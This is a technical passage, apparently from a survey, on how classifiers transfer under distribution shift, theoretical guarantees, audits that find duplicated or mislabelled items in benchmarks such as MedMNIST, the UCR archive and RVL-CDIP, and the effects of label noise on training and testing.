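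The researchers found the same problem in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting values, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but they checked that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

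D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, their term for the kind of failure in the ink example. In a structural failure, the model that works in practice has a lower test score, so a developer must give up some test accuracy to get it. With underspecification, a good model may be among those tied for the highest test score, and a developer can find it with a second test aimed at the expected change, without giving up test accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that better-scoring models mostly do better on changed data, but this doesn't help a developer choose between models with the same score.

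In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) trained a linear model on census data to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. They varied a penalty that makes the model use fewer of the 711 available input columns. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
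|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three models are nearly tied in California, where scores varied by about 0.2 points from one random split to another. In Texas the gap between the best and worst of them is more than nine points. Choosing the model with the top California score would have done little harm, since it scored only about half a point below the best one in Texas. But its California lead over the model that did worst in Texas was within the variation between splits. Aaronson and colleagues present this as an association between using fewer columns and transferring better, not as proof that one causes the other.

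### When a guarantee is possible

Theory guarantees transfer under some conditions. The simplest case is a covariate shift in which every kind of input in the target domain also occurs in the source domain. The correct labels don't change, so the classifier still misclassifies any input it misclassified before.

Suppose that no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the dataset. Then the inputs that the classifier gets wrong can't be more than ten times as common either, so the error in use is at most ten times the source error. A classifier with a 1% source error has at most a 10% error in use, and one with 0.1% has at most 1%. Unlike in the example with the Ben-David bound, a tenfold lower source error gives a tenfold better guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues use the same ratio in a theorem about training. If an input can become ten times as common, the developer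 needs somewhat more than ten times as many training examples for the same guarantee.

If the developer knows how the mix of inputs changes, the estimate can be much more exact. For example, a road-image classifier that errs on 0.1% of daytime pictures and 2% of night pictures has an error rate of 0.29% on a dataset with 90% daytime and 10% night pictures. If half of the pictures in use are taken at night, and they resemble the night pictures in the dataset, the error rate in use will be 1.05%. This is a form of importance weighting, in which each test case is weighted by how much more common its kind is in use than in the test set. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for classifiers trained with such weights, which weakens as the source and target domains become less alike and as the source sample shrinks. When the weights are very unequal,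 the estimate depends on a handful of cases. If the test set of 10,000 had only ten night pictures, those ten would carry half of the weight in the estimate.

No weighting can help with inputs that never occur in the source domain. Suppose 5% of a hospital's cases are of a kind that is not in the dataset, and a second hospital is identical except that the correct labels for those new cases are reversed. The developer cannot determine from the source data which hospital is the real one. Any classifier will be wrong on at least half of the new cases, or at least 2.5% of all cases, in one of the two hospitals, even if its test score was perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states a general version of this result. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a related one about learned representations, the internal descriptions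 of inputs that a network computes. If a representation is learned without information about the target domain and helps in some target domain, it does worse than no information at all in infinitely many others.

Unlabelled cases from the target domain show whether its inputs overlap with those of the source domain, but not whether the labels still mean the same thing. Some methods try to fix a shift by training a network to represent the two domains alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the representations match and the source error is small, but transfer can still fail. This can happen if the network represents sick patients from one hospital the same way as healthy patients from the other.

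Learning may be impractical even under favorable assumptions. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when the two domains are very closely related and a simple rule fits the target perfectly. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

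Aaronson and colleagues argue that the usual theory's conditions are too strict for the cases people care about. They imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, then used on photographs where that pixel is yellow. The divergence between the two domains can be as large as possible, so the Ben-David bound guarantees nothing, yet nobody seriously expects the network to fail. It could fail in principle, because the rule "answer correctly if the pixel is red and wrongly if it is yellow" fits the training data perfectly. Any explanation of why networks don't learn that rule has to assume something about which rules they tend to learn.

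They propose that learners favor rules that use few features. If the correct label depends on at most *k* of the *n* input features, and the classifier also uses at most *k* and fits all its training examples, then with enough examples it will transfer to any target domain in which those features have the same joint distribution as in training. The rest of the input can change completely. The required number of training examples includes a term proportional to *k* log *n*, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles that term.

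This makes the "no useful shortcut" condition precise. A shortcut that the classifier ignores can change freely, but one that it uses must keep the same joint distribution with the features that determine the label. The cat-and-dog rule breaks the condition because it uses the pixel. Developers would find this hard to check for a large network, whose features may be mixtures of thousands of pixels. The researchers extend the theorem to such mixtures but leave open how to efficiently identify the ones that matter. When no rule fits every label, their guarantee also includes λ.

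Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens a Ben-David-type bound by removing one term, the lowest training error that any classifier in the class can reach. The paper does this by changing the training goal so that the classifier must disagree with each candidate rule no more often than that rule disagrees with the training labels. The gain is small for near-perfect classifiers. If one classifier in the class already has an error of 1%, the removed term is at most one percentage point. The divergence and λ remain in the bound, and impossibility theorems by Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) imply that λ can't be removed in the worst case.

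The same work belongs to a line of research on learners that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either produce a classifier with a guarantee or reject the target data. They must accept if the inputs haven't changed. This would suit a high-stakes setting, where a refusal is much better than an unjustified guarantee, but it can require a lot of computation. Stavropoulos proves a lower bound on the computation needed for linear classifiers with bell-curve inputs, which applies to a broad family of algorithms. With *d* input features, the computation grows at least as fast as *d* raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the extra error that the guarantee allows. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% multiplies that exponent by ten. Even when the learner accepts, λ remains in the guarantee, so the developer needs either labelled cases from the place of use or some other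 reason to believe that one rule works in both places.

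## Audits of small, clean benchmarks

Learning theory's guarantees depend on the source error, but near-perfect scores on small datasets don't always measure it. Some scores are computed on the training examples themselves, and others on test sets that contain many copies of training examples. Auditors have also found classifiers that are nearly perfect at tasks with no practical use.

### Training until no errors remain

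The strongest claims for perfect accuracy come from Bo Deng, a mathematician at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Ordinary training of a network's weights, its internal numbers, often stalls while a few training examples are still wrong. Deng (2023), in *Error-free Training for Artificial Neural Network*, describes a way to get rid of the remaining errors:

1. Train the network in the usual way, then separate the training examples it gets right from those it gets wrong.
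2. Build a temporary dataset in which each wrong example gives way to a copy of a right one, preferably with the same label. The network is already 100% accurate on this dataset.
3. Gradually turn the copies back into the original examples, retraining the network along the way to keep its accuracy at 100%.

The third step uses a homotopy, a continuous path from one mathematical object to another. If *D̄* is the temporary dataset and *D* the original one, the network trains on (1 − λ)*D̄* + λ*D* while λ rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the network misclassifies a badly drawn 7, and a clear 7 takes its place. A pixel with a brightness of 0.8 in the clear digit and 0.2 in the bad one has a brightness of 0.65 at λ = 0.25. The blended digit is still close to the clear one, so the network should need only a small adjustment to classify it correctly. If training doesn't find that adjustment, the algorithm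 goes back and raises λ by a smaller step. At λ = 1, the network trains on the original bad 7.

Deng proves that this path leads to an error-free network if, among other conditions, a stable error-free solution exists at every value of λ. On MNIST, networks with a single hidden layer of 20 to 100 units classified all 60,000 training digits correctly. Deng also plotted test accuracy and reported that it always ended higher than after ordinary training alone. He compares the 100% training accuracy with an earlier record of 99.87%, but that record was measured on test digits.

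*Toward Errorless Training ImageNet-1k* (Deng and Heath, 2025) defines learning as "not making the same mistake twice". This has practical appeal, since a hospital that reports a misread scan wants the next version of the software to read that scan correctly. But a lookup table of the training images, which could not classify new images, would also satisfy the definition.

Deng's medical results use MedMNIST, a collection of 18 datasets of small biomedical images, such as chest X-rays and tissue slides. Its builders made some of the tasks easier. According to *MedMNIST v2* (2021), they could merge or delete classes that were too hard to tell apart in such small images.

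Deng trained groups of small networks that vote on each image and reached 100% accuracy on 15 of the datasets. He attributed the three exceptions to images that appear twice with different labels, since a program that gives identical images the same answer must get at least one of them wrong. He counted 10 such images in ChestMNIST, 2,906 in OCTMNIST (retinal scans) and 885 in TissueMNIST, and reached 100% on each dataset after removing them. The ChestMNIST result covers only the first of 14 yes-or-no labels.

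These figures are all for training images, because Deng deliberately did not use MedMNIST's validation and test images. The homotopy step also mattered less than readers might infer from the headline result, because ordinary training had already reached 100% on 11 of the 18 datasets.

The ImageNet result is similar. Deng and Heath shrank more than 1.2 million pictures to 30 by 30 pixels and trained 1,360 small networks to vote on them. The best version was 98.3% accurate on the training pictures. They didn't test it on the held-out pictures, arguing that labelling faults could cause needless errors, but the earlier record they compared it with, 91.0%, was a score on held-out pictures. Ordinary training of the same architecture also reached 98.3%, and they concluded that the extra stage may not be worthwhile on datasets with labelling problems.

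They conjecture that double labelling explains the missing 1.7%, but they roughly estimate that about 1,400 images are double-labelled, while 1.7% of the dataset is more than 20,000 images. Some of the other errors may come from the voting, since networks that never trained on an image also vote on it.

Two MedMNIST datasets, OrganAMNIST and OrganSMNIST, are both used to classify which of 11 abdominal organs a CT image shows, but their images are slices of the body taken in different directions. *MedMNIST v2* reports that ResNets, a conventional type of image network, correctly classify 93.5 to 95.1% of held-out images on OrganAMNIST but only 77.0 to 78.5% on OrganSMNIST.

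| Dataset | Accuracy | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Deng) | 100% | training digits |
| 15 MedMNIST datasets (Deng) | 100% | training images |
| ChestMNIST, first label only (Deng) | 99.995% | training images |
| TissueMNIST (Deng) | 99.5% | training images |
| OCTMNIST (Deng) | 97.0% | training images |
| ImageNet (Deng and Heath) | 98.3% | training images |
| OrganAMNIST (ResNets) | 93.5–95.1% | held-out images |
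| OrganSMNIST (ResNets) | 77.0–78.5% | held-out images |

Deng's networks might do better or worse than the ResNets on held-out images. But he reports 100% for both organ datasets, so his figures don't show that one task is much harder than the other.

Deng uses all the data because, he argues, a classifier divides the space of possible images into cells around its training examples, and leaving examples out makes the cells less accurate. This is a good reason to train the final version on everything, but a developer can still measure accuracy on held-out data first. In 2023 Deng suggested choosing an error-free network that does well on test data and then adding the test data to its training. *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning* (2023) points out that PathMNIST's test images come from a different medical centre than its training images. Testing the network on them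 before training on them would have shown how well it transfers to another hospital.

### Fitting random labels

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. A standard image network still learned the label of every training photograph, but it got only about 10% of the test photographs right, no better than guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it again learned the label of every training photograph and got between 86% and 89% of the test photographs right.

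A classifier with a perfect training score may therefore have learned a great deal or nothing useful. The rule of three doesn't apply to training scores, because it assumes that the developer fixed the classifier before looking at the cases, whereas training chooses weights to fit those cases.

Deng's guarantee makes this problem worse. He argues that his method can reach 100% accuracy on any finite dataset without double labelling. If so, it would also reach 100% on X-rays whose diagnoses had been shuffled at random, as long as no X-ray appeared twice. So reaching 100% with the real diagnoses is not evidence that the network has learned anything about disease. We need a result that could have turned out badly, such as a score on held-out images.

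Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. Still, Deng has a point when he calls it an urban legend. The network trained on CIFAR-10's true labels fitted them perfectly and did well on new photographs. A simpler example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. It makes no errors on distinct training images, because each one is most similar to itself. It also classifies new handwritten digits well, because digits that look alike usually have the same label. If the labels were random, the label of the most similar image would carry no information about the right answer.

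Fitting every training example is riskier when some labels are wrong. *Robust Learning at Noisy Labeled Medical Images* (2019) corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels in a set of skin-lesion images and trained a 101-layer network on each version. Training error always fell to zero, but performance on the official test images got worse as the corruption increased.

Deng's method would catch only some of these mistakes, because it finds them through contradictions. If an X-ray appears only once, with the wrong diagnosis, nothing contradicts that diagnosis, so the network learns it perfectly and will keep repeating it.

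### Copies in the test set

A held-out test is informative only if its items are new to the classifier. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* for the standard archives of time-series classification, where each item is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat or a day's electricity use. They computed a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each sequence to find matches between the training and test sets. They then compared the accuracy of one classifier, MiniRocket, on the matching test items and on the rest.

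| Dataset | Repeated test items | Accuracy on repeated items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF | 79 of 173 | 100% | 68.1% |
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 99.2% | 72.2% |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 36.5% | 75.2% |
| InlineSkate | 6 of 550 | 100% | 47.1% |

PEMS-SF contains traffic measurements from freeways around San Francisco, and the task is to identify the day of the week. It is one of ten datasets that researchers commonly use to compare methods, according to *RTSM* (2026). The two accuracies in the table combine to an overall score of about 83%, almost 15 points above the accuracy on new items.

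Copies don't always inflate a score this much. More than a third of the PowerCons test items are copies, but MiniRocket is almost as accurate on the others. In ElectricDevices, some copies have conflicting labels, so they lower the score.

Seventeen of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the main collection for single-variable time series, contain exact copies. In another 24, the training and test sets share a source, such as the same person, in a way that undermines the test. For 65 more, the documentation is not detailed enough to tell.

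Checking for identical files can miss copies that matter. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited ten benchmarks for recognizing malicious software from pictures. Most turn a program into a picture by treating its bytes as pixel brightness. A classifier then sorts the pictures, usually into families of related malware. Papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies of 97 to 99%.

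The builders of these datasets usually remove duplicates by hashing the program files. But two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate have different hashes and can produce the same picture. Larson and Leach therefore compared the pixels. They also computed a 64-bit perceptual hash for every picture. Pictures that look alike have similar perceptual hashes, and they counted two pictures as near-duplicates if their hashes differed in at most four bits. They found that 50.6% of the test pictures in a benchmark called MaleVis had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. An earlier audit that they cite found near-duplicates for 3.3% of test images in CIFAR-10.

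They then trained ResNet-50 on two versions of each of seven benchmarks. One version used an ordinary random split, and the other kept only one image from each group of near-duplicates.

| Benchmark | Random split | Without near-duplicates | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.49 ± 0.57 |
| Dumpware10 | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| MaleVis | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
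| AndroDex | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
| MOTIF | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.52 ± 2.23 |

After near-duplicates were removed, the error rate on MaleVis rose from 3.6% to 9.7%. The removal also shrank the training set, which could have caused the rise. Larson and Leach therefore put the near-duplicates back into the training set, except those of test pictures. On the five benchmarks where accuracy had clearly dropped, this changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so the original scores had depended on near-duplicates of the test pictures.

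The same researchers audited RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. It is the standard test for document classification, though not a small one, and the best reported score is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The share was 82% for specifications, which tend to follow a template, and 12% for letters. A new random split wouldn't help, because the duplicates are spread throughout the collection.

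Models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the test pages without a detected duplicate. To check whether those pages were harder, Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. Accuracy changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points for six of them, which suggests that the pages were not harder. But it changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points for four general-purpose language models, so difficulty may explain a little of the loss.

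Large language models create another way for test items to leak. *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that images from MedMNIST, which has been public since 2020, may be in the models' training data. An auditor can't check this by comparing a benchmark's own training and test files.

### Labels that answer a different question

A classifier can also score well on new items because the task is different from the one its name suggests. The pigs in the title of *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* come from a study that tested whether signals such as airway pressure could reveal bleeding before it became critical. The UCR archive uses the same recordings for a different task, identifying which of 52 pigs produced each one. *TimEE* (2026) compares methods on the arterial-pressure version of this task and reports accuracies from 17% to 100%. Even the perfect score is no evidence that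 the method can detect bleeding.

Swelam and colleagues judged 52 of the archive's 128 tasks to be artificial. In one, the classifier must identify on which of two dates, five days apart, each heartbeat from a single person was recorded. In another, GunPoint, it must tell whether an actor is drawing a gun or just pointing. The archive's curators staged the GunPoint recordings in 2003, and two methods in the *TimEE* comparison score 100% on them. AI agents did much of the reading for this audit, so a few verdicts may be wrong, although the researchers settled cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence.

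The labels in Virus-MNIST come from k-means, an algorithm that groups items by similarity without using any existing labels. Larson and Leach ran k-means again on the raw bytes and recovered 77% of the published labels. A classifier that scores high on this benchmark is therefore largely reproducing the k-means groups, which may not correspond to real malware families.

The categories in RVL-CDIP are sensible, but most pages carry an identification code that a classifier can use as a shortcut. The documents come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties stamped the codes on them. Documents of the same type tend to have neighbouring numbers. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on information about the codes alone, and it chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When they erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy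 of a published model called Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

However, most models didn't need the codes. When Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on pages without them, the models scored at most one point lower than versions trained and tested with the codes.

### What survives the audits

Some near-perfect scores hold up when near-duplicates are removed. About a third of Malimg's test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, but removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by only half a point, within the margin of error. A high rate of duplication therefore doesn't show that a score is badly inflated. Malimg also seems to be an easy benchmark, since a simple model using only 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails scored 98.4% on the ordinary split.

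An increase of half a percentage point in the error rate can still matter in a high-stakes setting. The measured error rate on Malimg rose from 0.39% to 0.89%, but the experiment was too small to show whether the true error rate had more than doubled or not increased at all. The new test set also contained no images from three of the 25 families, because those families had so few distinct images.

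A score that holds up when duplicates are removed can still fall under other changes. Dumpware10, which showed no clear drop in the duplication test, provides each program as a picture at four widths. The width determines where each row of bytes ends. When Larson and Leach trained a network on one width and tested it on another, accuracy fell by about 20 points, although the programs were the same.

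After Larson and Leach corrected RVL-CDIP's labels and removed the duplicates and the codes, the accuracy of their best retrained model, LayoutLMv3, rose from 94.8% to 96.5%. About one label in ten had been wrong, and these errors had lowered accuracy more than the duplicates had raised it. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, because they also dropped pages whose category their review couldn't settle.

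Small datasets are also good for finding faults in a method. If a new training method can't learn to read MNIST digits, its developer finds out with little effort that something is wrong. Deng's own method failed on MNIST for some starting weights when the network used a common type of unit, most likely because the function being minimized had sharp corners. With a smoother unit, the method worked from the same range of starting weights and trained the network at least three times faster.

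The builders of these datasets often recommend this kind of use. The website of *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon* presents the small images as suitable for rapid prototyping and warns that the dataset is "NOT intended for clinical use". Swelam and colleagues consider the UCR archive a reasonable way to compare algorithms, even though they don't accept its overall rankings as a measure of readiness for real use.

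Error-free training can expose faults in the data too. *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning* treated every original label in OCTMNIST as correct, but Deng later counted 2,906 double-labelled images in OCTMNIST's training set. Comparing hashes would have found any exact copies with much less computation.

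## Label noise in training and in testing

In RVL-CDIP, wrong labels distorted the scores more than duplicates did. A wrong label in a test set makes the score wrong even if the classifier is fine. Training on wrong labels can cause the classifier itself to make errors, which a test with correct labels will reveal.

### Finding wrong labels in test sets

It is expensive to have people check every label in a large test set, so auditors first use a program to pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a popular method:

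1. Train a classifier on part of the data and record its predicted probabilities for the rest. Rotate the parts until every example has predictions from a classifier that never trained on it.
2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable one if there are several. Count the example in a table, with its given label as the row and the class found as the column. Skip examples that reach no threshold.
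4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The counts off the diagonal now estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Flag that many examples, starting with those whose given label is least probable compared with the best alternative.

Suppose images labelled "dog" get an average dog probability of 0.8, and images labelled "fox" get an average fox probability of 0.6. An image labelled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a probable dog. One with a dog probability of 0.7 and a fox probability of 0.3 counts as neither, because both probabilities are below those averages. If 72 of the 100 images labelled "fox" count as foxes, 8 as dogs and 20 as neither, step 4 scales the 72 and 8 up to 90 and 10, giving an estimated ten wrong labels.

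Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten popular datasets. They showed each flagged item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, along with clear examples of the given label and of the label the classifier predicted. The workers could choose either label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, the researchers counted it as an error. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

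| Dataset | Contents | Items checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
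| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only the labels that the program had flagged. For ImageNet, experts reviewed 1,934 images, about half of them unflagged, and spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' five. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged labels, which would put ImageNet's error rate closer to 20%. But they preferred the classifier's alternative label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images. Both labels fitted another 9.1%, so many of the extra "errors" are images with more than one correct label.

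Confident learning can also miss most of the errors in a dataset. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, planted random errors in 5% of the training and validation labels of several MedMNIST datasets. On chest X-rays, confident learning found 42% of the planted errors with one pretrained network and 16.5% with another, although more than 90% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On a small set of breast images, it found none with either network. Chaudhry and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which found 80 to 85% of the errors in the X-rays but also did badly on the breast images. An audit that finds few errors is therefore weak evidence that a medical dataset is clean.

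In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the 1,428 images where the workers agreed on a correction, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Larger networks may score higher on the original labels because they are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes and so repeat them. The researchers estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole corrected test if the share of these corrected images rose from 2.9% to 9%.

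This probably overstates the effect. The audit used a ResNet-50 to pick out the suspicious ImageNet labels and propose corrections, so the subset consists of images on which that network's prediction differed from the original label and the workers chose the prediction. Similar networks, such as ResNet-18, would tend to do well on these images for that reason alone.

### Why wrong labels limit what a test can certify

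Suppose a fraction *e* of the labels in a test set are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Only the mislabelled items can be scored incorrectly, so the measured accuracy *m* differs from the true accuracy on the test set by at most *e*. The true accuracy is therefore at least *m* − *e*. Since *m* can't exceed 1, the test can't guarantee a true accuracy above 1 − *e*.

If a fraction *e* of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that is right about every item scores 1 − *e*, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A perfect score requires repeating those wrong labels, so it means a true accuracy of 1 − *e* on the test items.

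If 15 of the 10,000 MNIST test labels are wrong, a program that read every digit correctly would score 99.85%. A program that misread 15 correctly labelled digits and repeated all 15 wrong labels would get the same score, although its true accuracy would be 99.70%. The 99.87% record that Deng cites means 13 disagreements with the labels. If the Mechanical Turk workers were right about all 15 errors, the record-holding program got credit for at least two wrong answers.

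A developer can get past this limit with an extra assumption. If a classifier for two classes makes its mistakes independently of the labellers, then

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*,

where *a* is the true accuracy. The first term covers items where the classifier and the label are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong and therefore agree. With *e* = 1% and *m* = 98.9%, this gives a true accuracy of about 99.9%. But if *e* is really 0.9%, the true accuracy is only 99.8%, so the classifier makes twice as many errors. A developer would have to know the rate of wrong labels very precisely. Independence is also doubtful, since a blurred scan is hard for both people and programs.

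### Random mistakes in training labels

Neural networks can learn from training data in which most of the labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept one correct label for each training image and added copies of the images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small image network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST's correctly labeled test digits. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

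This works because random mistakes mostly cancel out. Among 100 random labels for images of a 7, each of the ten digits appears about ten times. The one correct label brings the count for "7" to about 11, against about ten for every other digit. Training adjusts the network's weights using the average over a batch of examples. In that average, the adjustments from random labels mostly cancel, while those from correct labels add up.

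The network can learn from this small surplus only if it has enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, the network did about as well as with uniform noise until the most common wrong label became almost as common as the right one.

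An accuracy of 91% is impressive with so few correct labels, but it is well short of near-perfect. Rolnick and colleagues note that clean labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones. At lower noise levels, the drop in accuracy can be small. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, 2026) trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease, and repeated the training with 6% of the labels reversed at random. Its best accuracy fell from 96.57% to 95.93%, a difference of nine images in a test set of 1,400, which could easily be chance.

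### Systematic mistakes in training labels

In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the image. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, point out that real labelling errors often depend on the example. A tired worker may mislabel any image, but a worker who can't recognize an unusual example will tend to mislabel similar ones too.

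Suppose a training set contains scans of 1,000 tumours, 900 large and 100 small, and a labeller has wrongly marked 10% of these scans "harmless". In one version the mistakes are random, and in the other the labeller missed every small tumour. All the scans without a tumour have the correct label, and the classifier learns the most common label for each kind of scan.

| | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
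|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Large tumours labelled "tumour" | 810 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Small tumours labelled "tumour" | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| What the classifier calls a small tumour | tumour | harmless |
| Tumours it catches | 100% | 90% |
| Its agreement with new tumour labels from the same labeller | 90% | 100% |

A classifier trained on labels with random mistakes ends up more accurate than its labels, but one trained on the systematic mistakes misses every small tumour and still gets a perfect score on a test set that the same labeller prepared. A classifier that found the small tumours would score only 90% on that test set. Collecting ten times as many scans wouldn't help, because the new scans would include another 900 mislabelled small tumours.

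A program that looks for label errors would probably miss these too. Confident learning, one such method, assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Here the classifier would confidently predict "harmless" for the small tumours, which matches their labels, so the program would not flag them.

Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they tested their detector, which tracks how a network's error on each image changes during training. It found 75% of the labels they had reversed. It typically missed images that resembled the other class, such as diseased eyes with only small lesions and healthy eyes photographed through a stained lens. Doctors probably make many of their real mistakes on such images. If so, tests that plant errors at random make detectors look better than they are.

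Cleaning the training labels can still be worthwhile. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray labels with 10% random errors. Removing the images their detector flagged and retraining the network cut its test errors by about a third, compared with 6% for standard confident learning.

Deleting examples flagged as label errors can also do harm when one class is rare. Classifiers are often underconfident about rare classes, so a detector may flag unusual but correctly labeled examples as errors. Chibane and colleagues showed this on an artificial dataset with 10% of the examples in one class and five planted errors in each class. An uncalibrated detector gave its lowest trust scores to the rare class, while a calibrated one flagged examples from both. In a high-stakes setting the rare class is usually the dangerous one, and deleting its most unusual examples could make the classifier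 more likely to miss dangerous cases.

### When a better test score means worse performance elsewhere

Miller and colleagues found that models with better test scores usually also score better on changed data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". This relation can fail when networks memorize wrong labels, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can even become negative.

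Their theory concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add up the results and choose a class by the sign of the total. A few signal features completely determine the correct label, and the rest, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to the task. The distribution shift changes only the nuisance features, so it would not affect a classifier that ignored them.

If a training example has the wrong label, its signal features point to the right class, so a classifier can fit the wrong label only by using nuisance features. It therefore gives weight to whatever irrelevant details distinguish the mislabelled examples. Sanyal and colleagues prove for one simple type of linear model that a suitable kind of label noise makes some of these nuisance weights large.

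Their main theorem then gives a lower limit on the damage from a shift. Let *k* be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem has three conditions on the classifier:

- **Sensitivity.** The size of every nuisance weight in use lies between τ and *M*.
- **Misalignment.** On average, the shift pushes the nuisance features against their weights. If *wᵢ* is the weight of nuisance feature *i* and *νᵢ* is its average shift, then −Σ*wᵢνᵢ* / Σ|*wᵢ*| is at least some positive number γ.
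- **Small margin.** No example that the classifier calls positive has a total above τγ*k*.

The nuisance features must also shift independently of each other, with random variation no more extreme than a bell curve of standard deviation σ. If *C* is the largest total among positive examples, the probability that the shift pushes any given one of them to zero or below is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²).

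Under the misalignment condition, the shift lowers the total by at least τγ*k* on average. When this drop exceeds *C*, most positive examples cross the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier uses 100 nuisance features with weights of size 0.1, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 against its weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If no total exceeds 1.5, the average drop is 2.5, Γ is 2, and at least 86% of the positive examples cross the boundary. With 200 nuisance features and the same limit on the total, Γ is about 12 and nearly all of them cross.

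Sanyal and colleagues also relax the small-margin condition. If it holds comfortably for only some examples, a weaker version of the result applies to those examples.

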